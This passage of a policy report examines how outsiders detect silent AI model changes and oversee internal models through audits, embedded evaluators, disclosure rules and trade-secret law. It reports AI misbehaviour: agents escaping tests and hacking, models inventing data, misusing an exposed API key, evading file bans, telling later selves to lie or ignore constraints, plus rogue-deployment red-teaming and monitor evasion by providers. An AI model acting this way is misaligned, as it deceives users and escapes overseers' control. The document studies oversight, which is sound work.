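5. Work out how often a difference that large would occur by chance.

Step 2, collecting answers for comparison, has to happen before the change. If the model is open-weight, a tester can get those answers from the published weights instead. With a closed model, nobody outside the company can go back and collect answers from last month's version. Quiet deployment is a particular problem because outsiders can't start collecting answers from a model they haven't heard of.

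Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the difference in step 4 with a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 × E[k(a, b)]

Here *a* and *a′* are two different answers from the first date, *b* and *b′* are two from the second, and E means the average over all such pairs. *k* measures how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues count the positions where both answers have the same token. If the model hasn't changed, answers from different dates should be about as similar as answers from the same date, and the MMD will be close to zero.

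For example, suppose a tester asks a model to name an animal in two words, four times in January and four times in June.

- January: red fox, red fox, red deer, grey fox
- June: grey wolf, grey wolf, grey fox, red wolf

The four January answers form six pairs. For example, "red fox" and "red fox" match in two positions, and "red fox" and "red deer" match in one. The six pairs have six matches in total, an average of 1. Pairs of June answers also average 1. Comparing each January answer with each June answer gives 16 pairs and nine matches, an average of 0.5625. The MMD is therefore 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5625 = 0.875.

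To judge whether an MMD of 0.875 is large, the tester divides the eight answers into two groups of four in every possible way. There are 70 ways to do this, and eight of them, including the real one, give an MMD of at least 0.875. The p-value is therefore 8/70, or about 0.11. Eight answers are too few for the tester to conclude, by the usual standard of 0.05, that the model has changed, even though its answers seem to have shifted from red foxes to grey wolves.

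In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of ten answers each, and compared up to 50 tokens per answer. They set the test to raise a false alarm 5% of the time. Across several kinds of quantization (reduced numerical precision) and watermarking (hidden marks in a model's text), the test detected the change in a median of 77.4% of trials. It was much worse at detecting the mildest quantization. It also usually detected further training, even when they trained the model on code and tested it on Wikipedia text.

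In the summer of 2024, they then tested 31 commercial endpoints, meaning particular models as sold by particular companies, that were all supposed to be serving Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that didn't fit the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

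Cai and colleagues got worse results from the same test, which rarely detected quantization in their smaller models. For a larger model, the test did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from the quantized version and the rest from the original. The routing and other faults at Anthropic affected at most 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. These faults may have changed the answers more than quantization does, but a test like this could easily have missed them.

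### Cheaper tests

One audit costs only a dollar, but auditing thousands of endpoints every hour would cost thousands of dollars an hour. Chauvin's group has developed two methods for checking at that scale.

The first method uses log probabilities. Before a model picks a token, it gives every possible token a probability, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. These numbers contain much more information than the chosen token alone. Chauvin and colleagues send the one-letter prompt "x", ask for one token back, and compare the average log probabilities from two periods. In experiments, this could detect a single step of additional training.

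The second needs only text. Chauvin and colleagues look for "border inputs", prompts for which the two most likely tokens are nearly tied. At temperature zero, an ordinary prompt nearly always produces the same token, but a border input sometimes produces one of the two and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so the prompt then produces the same token every time.

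If both tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same token three times in a row with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or one in four, which is far too often for a reliable alarm. With five border inputs, the chance that all five give repeated tokens is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand. The actual method averages the differences over five prompts with three answers each.

The table compares these tests by the cost of checking one endpoint every hour for a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The AUC is the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher suspicion score than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

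| Test | What the API has to provide | Cost per year | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | Text | $332 | 0.88 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | $146 | 0.67 |
| Log probabilities | Log probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Border inputs | Text at the lowest temperature | $2.20 | 0.90 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the older methods. Chauvin's group ran it, the models were small, and many of the changes were deliberately tiny. The border-input figures also come from a later experiment with more models. But these limitations are unlikely to explain a thousandfold difference in cost.

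An AUC of 0.9 also allows many mistakes. An hourly test with a 1% false alarm rate would raise about 88 false alarms per endpoint in a year. When Chauvin and colleagues used log probabilities to monitor 189 real endpoints for more than four months, they therefore counted only jumps of at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's usual level. They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable. The team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't answer, and the other two said they couldn't share details.

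They found no changes in 19 OpenAI endpoints. This doesn't contradict Facchini's result for gpt-4.1, since the monitoring ended in 2025 and would have ignored small shifts, but it is a reason to be cautious about that result.

The border-input method has had one clear success. Over 23 days it flagged 8 of 53 endpoints. For one of them, Together AI had recorded in its public changelog that it had started redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different model with 14 billion parameters.

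The cheap tests work worst on the models that matter most for dangerous capabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter returned log probabilities, and Anthropic's API didn't offer them when Cai and colleagues checked in March 2025. Border inputs need a temperature setting, which according to Facchini, Claude Fable 5.1 doesn't accept. They also fail when a model reasons before answering and the API hides the reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token. The larger border-input survey covered only endpoints that cost at most 50 cents per million tokens on average.

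Providers can make testing harder, too. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked one-token requests there but not on OpenAI's own API. There is no evidence that it did so to stop monitoring. A provider that wanted to cheat could recognise the test prompts, which would be easy if a prompt contained only "x", and send them to the original model while everyone else got the substitute.

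### What an alarm means

These tests can show that something changed, but not what changed or whether it is dangerous. In one case that Chauvin's team flagged, the probabilities were unchanged and only the text of the tokens differed, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer. Other flagged changes might come from new hardware, or from training that made the model better at writing malware.

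A large difference in outputs doesn't necessarily mean a large difference in performance either. Gao and colleagues compared the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between pairs of endpoints with the difference in their scores on a programming test. The MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in score differences. Some pairs gave very different answers but scored nearly the same, often because both did badly in different ways.

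More worryingly, a dangerous change may go undetected. If a provider removed a filter that blocks requests for help with hacking, the model's weights and its response to "x" would stay the same, so a one-token test would probably find nothing. Only someone who sent hacking requests before and after the change would notice. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers of AI models, warns that passing Model Equality Testing doesn't certify that a seller is providing the right model, because the test covers only the samples it compares.

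Cheap tests are most useful for deciding when to run expensive ones. Chauvin's team found 37 changes in about 43 endpoint-years of monitoring, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an evaluator who repeated a full set of dangerous-capability tests after every alarm would do so about once a year for each endpoint. That seems manageable for the few dozen most capable models, provided the terms of service allow it. The cheap test would miss changes to filters, so the evaluator would also need to repeat a small set of harmful requests regularly.

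### Three triggers for disclosure

It would be easier if providers just said when they changed something. Existing rules often require them to act after a "material" or "substantial" change, but rarely define these words in terms of how a model behaves. Abraham and Bucknall propose three more specific triggers:

- **Capability:** the model's score on a set of tests moves past a threshold, its refusals change significantly, or it gains a dangerous ability it didn't have before. The provider has to repeat the full safety evaluation.
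- **Drift:** the model's answers to a large set of prompts move past a threshold. The provider has to update its documentation.
- **Component:** the provider changes a part such as the system prompt, safety filter, routing or tools. It has to record this in a disclosure log within a fixed time.

Under this scheme, Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 would have required a log entry, and a full evaluation if it significantly changed what the model refused. An update like the one that made ChatGPT flatter its users in April 2025 might have set off the drift trigger. Abraham and Bucknall don't settle where the thresholds should be. If they are too low, providers will spend time documenting trivial changes and might put off fixing a filter because of the paperwork.

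A more basic objection, which Abraham and Bucknall raise themselves, is that providers could tune their models to the test set. A model might keep the same scores on the official prompts while changing everywhere else. This can happen even if nobody intends it. Facchini's audit compared two DeepSeek models and found that, among the founders each funded, the older model gave elite founders €30,400 more than others, while the newer one gave them only about €9,400 more. A regulator who looked only at those amounts would have seen a big improvement and missed that the gap in how often the two groups were funded had grown from 7 to 33 percentage points.

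Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the test questions regularly, or giving qualified outsiders a set that the provider never sees. Secret questions make it harder for a provider to tune its model to the test, but the public has to trust whoever holds them. Sending them through an ordinary API account also reveals them to the provider, as with tests of anonymous models.

The component trigger doesn't depend on test questions, but it does depend on honest reporting, since outsiders can't see a provider's routing rules or filters. The cheap tests could be most useful here, because if a monitor raises an alarm and the provider's log has no entry for that week, a regulator can ask the provider why. Together AI's changelog already explained the change flagged at the Mistral endpoint. Of the other seven endpoints that the border-input test flagged, only two had even a possible explanation. They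 served a DeepSeek model that Together AI had redirected at around the same time, but they belonged to other companies.

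## Models used only inside the company, and inspection in private

Every test in the previous section requires sending the model a prompt. When only a developer's own staff can use a model, outsiders can't do this, and they may not know the model exists. Whatever they learn comes from the developer, from inspectors the developer has let in, or from something going wrong in public.

### Why the best models stay inside first

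Some delay between internal use and public release is unavoidable, because developers test a model before they sell it and their staff start using it in the meantime. But the delay can be long. Acharya and Delaney point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. The public would have to wait months for that model.

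Companies also have a commercial reason to keep models internal, which the evaluator Apollo Research explained in its report *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). Research talent is an AI company's scarcest resource, so a model that can do part of a researcher's job is valuable before it earns anything from customers. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that its staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview. Keeping a model internal also stops competitors from studying it. Apollo expected companies to use their most advanced models internally for long periods, and perhaps never to release some of them.

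When a company uses a model only internally, customers never see it, so none of them can post a complaint like Deepa Gupta's. Independent testers have no API access, so they can't use any method that compares the model's answers. Journalists have no product to try and no outside users to interview, so they depend on what employees will tell them.

Apollo worried that these observers are absent just when the model is riskiest. Staff may use it with weaker safeguards than customers get. It may have permission to change code and run commands on the company's own systems, and the company may use it to help train the next model.

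Apollo described two ways that using models only inside a company could end badly. A model could help build its successor, which would help build the next one, until people could no longer follow what was happening. This would be worse if one of the models was secretly pursuing its own goals, since it could tamper with later models or hide copies of itself. Alternatively, a company, or a few people within it, could gain enormous power from models that nobody else knew about, possibly enough to stage a coup. Apollo proposed a mostly private remedy, in which companies would write a system card before using a model internally and share it with cleared employees and government agencies.

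Much of this was speculation in April 2025, but later incidents support the point about weaker safeguards. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, describes an internal test in which OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards. Anthropic's models hacked three companies during tests that also ran without the monitoring it uses on public versions. Testers often switch safeguards off on purpose, so their absence doesn't by itself show carelessness, but it can make the version inside the company more dangerous than any version customers use.

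*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks, to which some OpenAI staff had limited access. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests hadn't captured, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Defenders of small, quiet deployments hope for roughly this outcome, because the problems appeared while few people were using the model. However, outsiders know about the problems only because OpenAI chose to disclose them.

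In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, asked several AI companies how much testing they do before their staff get a new model. OpenAI answered that outside testers had finished their work after broad internal deployment. Another company said its outside tests came first, and a third said this was true only of the tests for hacking, scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own goals) and situational awareness (a model knowing, for example, that it is in a test).

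The answers about internal rules varied just as much. One company had no formal risk management requirements for internal use, while another required the same effort as for a public release. OpenAI said it would require extra safeguards during development for any model that reached, or that it forecast would reach, the "Critical" level in its safety framework, and that it had no such models. These answers are self-reported and more than a year old, but they suggest that the companies had no common practice in 2025.

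### What METR saw at four companies

In early 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR looked at the AI systems running inside four of the largest developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Each also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information could be published, and METR wrote the public version. Because METR was assessing companies rather than a particular model, it didn't need to wait for a release.

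METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It asked three questions, much as a detective would:

- **Means:** what harmful actions could the agents take?
- **Motive:** might they try?
- **Opportunity:** would the company's safeguards let them succeed?

METR could draw on the three weeks David Rein spent attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, he was told to imagine he was an evil Claude and work out how to start a rogue deployment without getting caught.

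METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months. No customer could have reached this conclusion, because it depended on how the companies monitored their own agents.

The public version included a statement that the companies had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The companies also had no right to approve the report as a whole, which METR called an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

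METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development so far. That may well be right, but METR also openly acknowledged compromises. It noted a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies it assesses.

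The biggest compromise was that any company could leave silently before approving the use of its information. If METR had started with six companies and two had left after reading their private reports, the public would still have seen a report about four companies, probably with a more reassuring conclusion. There is no evidence that any company did this, but the terms make such evidence hard to find.

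### Inspectors with a desk in the building

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with "employee-like access". Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI.

Anthropic went first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team had six members, with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic said it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The evaluators see the evidence and give the public their conclusions. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto those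 conclusions but can require the evaluators to redact some sensitive information.

On November 5, 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

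The redaction statement was much less reassuring this time. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. In response, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see roughly where evidence is missing, but they still have to trust METR about what that evidence contained.

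The same exercise provided the best available example of what an inspector can add. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a lot, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

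The public sentence was defensible, but it would have left readers more confident than Anthropic was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low. It also thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

OpenAI's version followed on November 16, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes their terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published their own accounts, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

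| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
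| Goodfire | What happens inside models as they train | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; publishes some findings |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can also delay publication. Its protocols include disclosure periods, and *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked for time to fix findings before assessors publish them.

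Transluce accepted a more serious restriction. Its staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish any results about such models. The complete findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce's public report will therefore cover only released models, which other testers can also examine, and leave out the internal model, which no customer can test.

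Critics quickly pointed out that this wasn't what Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce wrote that its access is not "employee-like".

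### A list of things to disclose

Besides inspection, Charnock and colleagues propose another way to find out about internal models: developers would answer a standard list of questions. The list covers models that do sensitive work inside the company, such as writing training code or generating training data, even if customers can use the same models. It has four categories, and they admit that each has drawbacks.

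| Category | Examples of what a developer would disclose | Costs to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on tests of AI research skills; share of computing power spent running them | Reveals research strategy; may push rivals to speed up; the tests are laborious |
| Usage | What tasks the models do; how long they work without human steering; how much of their work on training systems an expert reviews | Reveals workflows to rivals; may attract bad publicity or regulators |
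| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors the models; how it has tried to defeat its own safeguards | Could help attackers, or a misbehaving model, get around them; exposes weak safeguards |
| Governance | Who has access; which uses the company prohibits; how it responds to worrying behaviour | Exposes poor internal processes; may discourage companies from examining themselves closely |

They propose addressing most of these drawbacks by giving summaries to the public and details to regulators and trusted third parties. A developer that didn't want to reveal a new family of models could tell regulators first and the public after a short delay. It could also publish a rough measure of computing power instead of exact figures.

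Private inspection works well for protecting trade secrets and security details. It protects companies less well from embarrassment, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, because a regulator who reads about poor practices in private may still object to them. That is hardly a drawback for the public, since finding poor practices is one reason to have a regulator. The more worrying problem is that a company might avoid looking for faults so that it has none to disclose.

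For developers that won't answer everything, the paper picks out four questions that offer a lot of benefit for little burden:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do the capabilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safety mitigations are in place?
- What proportion of changes to its training systems does a human expert review, and how?

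Asking developers what their internal models can do matters most for finding dangerous capabilities. If a developer said that its internal model was far better at hacking than any model on sale, people who defend computer networks would know to prepare, even though they couldn't test the model. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic disclosed this kind of jump for Mythos before releasing it, so such disclosure is possible.

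Under one proposal, a company would update its report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of internal models changes significantly. Reports tied to releases would miss models that are never released.

The weak point is that a developer could understate a risk and nobody outside could tell. Charnock and colleagues think the incentive to do so is small, because published statements leave a record that regulators can use later if the statements turn out to be misleading. This might deter outright lies, but it would do less to prevent statements like Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2", which was accurate enough but left out the most interesting part. Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the omission, which is a good argument for combining the list with inspectors.

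### OpenAI's reports of misbehaviour

Internal models sometimes leave public traces that outsiders can find. On September 4, 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on about 17,000 posts they had found by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the edit history. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

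The framework appeared on September 16. Pearl (2026) explains in *‘Be Transparent Only If Asked’* that OpenAI wants to publish reports of misaligned behaviour (roughly, a model doing things its developer or user doesn't want) soon after seeing it, even if it hasn't fully explained or fixed it. This change is useful because waiting for a complete explanation can delay a report for a very long time.

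OpenAI published six reports with it, covering the previous six months. At least four involved unreleased or internal models. In training, one model wrote summaries of its work for its later self, and 27 of them contained instructions to ignore its constraints. Another was looking for data on residents' incomes in a California county. It tried to register on the county's website with a throwaway email address, then tried an API key left exposed online, and finally made up plausible numbers. A third needed a source to cite, so it tried to upload its data to the internet and cite the upload. Copies of a fourth got around a ban on exchanging local files by putting them on a public file-hosting service.

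The other two reports covered GPT-5.6 Sol, which during training sometimes told its later self to lie to users, and various models that used an internal code repository as a message board.

Outsiders can act on these reports. A researcher who reads about the county data can check whether released models also invent numbers when a search fails, and another developer can look for the same tricks in its own training runs. The reports also show that these models will go onto the public internet for fairly trivial goals, which a list of benchmark scores wouldn't reveal.

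But the reports cover what models tend to do, not what they are able to do, so they can miss dangerous capabilities. A model could be extremely good at breaking into power stations and never appear in a misalignment report, because it had never misbehaved. OpenAI also decides which incidents to report, and outsiders can't rerun its searches. Outsiders would probably have waited longer for any framework if the Nightingale researchers hadn't found the wiki first.

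### Whether inspectors can replace the public

The best argument for private inspection is that the public could find out little without it. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo argues that testing a finished model shortly before release couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and on how staff respond to warnings, and customers never see either.

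Inspectors have found real problems, too. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their safety filters. The testers found several ways past them, including universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards on almost any request), and the companies used the results to strengthen the filters. In the earlier comparison of many shallow inspections with a few deep ones, even one inspector with a modest chance of success is a big improvement for an internal model, because no ordinary outsiders examine it.

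Even with private inspection, the public still has reason to ask about internal models, partly because the companies choose their inspectors. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who will work there, and can screen them for security and conflicts of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire turned it down, but a possible takeover target is an odd choice of independent assessor, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks more like contract work.

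Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. He also thinks METR has too few people for the job.

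This judgement of METR's work seems too harsh. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the acceleration study beyond free use of its models, and it has criticised the company in public. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it expected the public version to change. It disagreed with Anthropic again in November about the early-warning threshold.

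Gyges has a stronger argument about authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some banking regulators place inside banks. But a bank can't remove its supervisor, while Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke any power METR has over it. If METR found something alarming, it could tell Anthropic and, subject to redactions, the public, but it couldn't order anyone to switch the model off.

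OpenAI's assessors are in a similar position. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee, but both are part of OpenAI. The joint safety board that Microsoft reportedly bypassed in India was also internal. A regulator might have more power, but Transluce's terms don't provide for sending one the unredacted findings.

The public can mainly check whether the inspectors had a fair chance to look. METR can say when redactions affected its conclusions, and Transluce will list what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. These rights don't let anyone check the findings themselves, but they are valuable because without them a report based on a thorough search could look much like one based only on what the company chose to show.

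A developer can easily provide some of the benefits of publicity by announcing that an internal model exists and roughly how it differs from the public ones, without giving anyone access. People outside would then know what to ask the company, its inspectors and their own governments. The wiki researchers found something OpenAI hadn't disclosed, even though they had no special access to its systems.

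The right to talk about limits on access has already been tested once. On December 4, less than three weeks after the pilot was announced, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's access, according to Apollo. Apollo might therefore be unable to tell whether the models can act against users, or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it if they did.

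## Trade secrets and contracts as limits on outside testing

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. Companies in every industry keep information from their rivals for this reason, and trade secret law lets a developer refuse to tell outsiders how its model works. The law doesn't stop outsiders from testing the model to find out, but the developer's terms of service might.

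### What counts as a trade secret

Under the U.S. Code (2021), almost any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures to keep such information secret", and the information must have economic value because other people don't generally know it and can't readily find it out. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) has a very similar definition.

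Trade secrecy often suits AI companies better than a patent would. To get a patent, an inventor has to apply and publish how the invention works, and the patent normally expires 20 years after the application. A trade secret needs no application and lasts as long as it stays secret. Bambauer, in *Secrecy Is Dead*, predicted that innovators would have to rely more on trade secrets, partly because changes to the law had made patents more expensive in some cases and impossible to get in others.

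Publication destroys a trade secret, even if a government ordered the publication. A company that sues afterwards may get money, but it can't get the secret back. This helps explain why a company might fight a disclosure law before complying with it.

Trade secret protection also has limits. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1839* explains that US law prohibits getting a secret by theft, bribery or spying, but allows reverse engineering and independent discovery. In the EU, people may observe, study or test a product that is available to the public, according to WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. So the testers who worked out from token counts that Ox Alpha came from Z.ai presumably weren't stealing a trade secret, even though Z.ai was trying to stay anonymous. The EU also has an exception for freedom of expression, which could protect a journalist who publishes a leaked secret.

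### How a model is built and what it can do

Outsiders looking for dangerous capabilities mostly don't need the information that rivals want most, such as the weights, the training code or the exact mix of data. Someone worried about attacks on water plants, for example, wants to know whether the model can break into the plants' control software, how the developer tested that, and what would stop a customer from trying it.

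Hattingh (2025) points out in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that system prompts, research ideas and even knowledge of what doesn't work can qualify as trade secrets. So can the fact that a developer has achieved a particular capability, if the developer keeps it secret and would lose an advantage by revealing it.

Specific details are easier to protect as trade secrets than general facts. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, explains that "nuts and bolts" information, such as a recipe, lets a competitor copy the product directly, while an abstract description reveals much less. A developer could say that it filters its training data without disclosing how the filter works.

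California has two disclosure laws that come close to this kind of information. AB 2013 covers training data and SB 53 covers catastrophic risk. Roughly, the information compares like this:

| Information | Value to a rival | Value to someone looking for danger | Public disclosure duty in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, training code, exact data mix | Very high | High for an inspector who can use them, low for most other people | None |
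| General description of the training data | Disputed | Some | AB 2013 |
| How the developer tests for catastrophic risks | Moderate, if the method is new | High, because a low score on a weak test means little | SB 53, in outline |
| What the tests found | Usually low, though news of a big advance could help | Very high | SB 53, as a summary |

Testing methods are the hardest case. Hattingh imagines a developer with a new and very efficient safety test that a competitor could copy after hearing the basic idea. The developer could legitimately redact the whole procedure, but then readers wouldn't know how much to trust the result.

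Whether a fact about a model's capabilities can be a trade secret also depends on who can use the model. If anyone with an account can measure how good a model is at hacking, that information is easy to get and probably isn't a trade secret. It can be one if only the developer's staff can use the model. Trade secret law therefore gives the most protection to information about the capabilities of internal models, which outsiders already know the least about.

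### Secret code in public systems

Legal scholars were debating software secrecy long before chatbots. David Levine's *Secrecy and Unaccountability* (2007) argued that public accountability should take priority over commercial secrecy when private companies supply public infrastructure, such as voting machines. Sonia Katyal's *The Paradox of Source Code Secrecy* (2019) argued for limiting source code secrecy to protect people's civil rights when software makes decisions about them.

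The problem is especially serious in criminal trials, where a defendant can go to prison on evidence that nobody on their side can examine. Prosecutors convicted Billy Ray Johnson largely with the results of TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program whose source code nobody outside the company that made it had examined. Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* that courts shouldn't give trade secrets a special privilege in criminal cases, because the privilege harms defendants and companies can protect their interests without it. *Innovating Criminal Justice* argues that developers don't need secrecy to produce well-designed tools, either.

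A similar program in New York eventually got an outside review. The city's medical examiner had built the Forensic Statistical Tool to estimate how strongly a mixed DNA sample pointed to a suspect. For years the office successfully opposed defence lawyers' requests for the source code. In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the office to give the code to the defence in one case, on condition that the defence keep it confidential. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that the program sometimes dropped data from its calculations without telling the user, which could change the odds it reported. The office defended its results. In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica asked the court to release the code, and Caproni lifted the restriction.

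Confidential access to the code was enough for Adams to find the fault. But while a judge can order a company to hand something over to a defendant, a researcher worried about an AI model usually can't get such an order. An expert also can't read a model's weights line by line like source code, so an outsider would often learn more from permission to test the model thoroughly than from access to the weights.

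### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

Since January 1, 2026, AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI that is publicly available to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists the 12 topics the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, whether they include personal or copyrighted material, and whether the developer cleaned or modified them. The law covers models released since 2022 and, unlike SB 53, has no exception for trade secrets.

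The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against models that help people build weapons of mass destruction. Without information about the data, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done this. Hattingh adds that such information can help people judge whether a model's training data contaminated its test results.

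A high-level summary might be too vague for either purpose. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad sources such as public material, partnerships and users, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). A biologist couldn't tell from that whether OpenAI had removed papers on making viruses more dangerous.

Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued California over the state's training data law on December 29, 2025. In its complaint, the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It posted a partial disclosure the next day but clearly didn't want to disclose more. Judge Jesus Bernal agreed that the company faced a credible risk of enforcement and could therefore sue, but on March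 4, 2026, he refused to block the law while the case continued.

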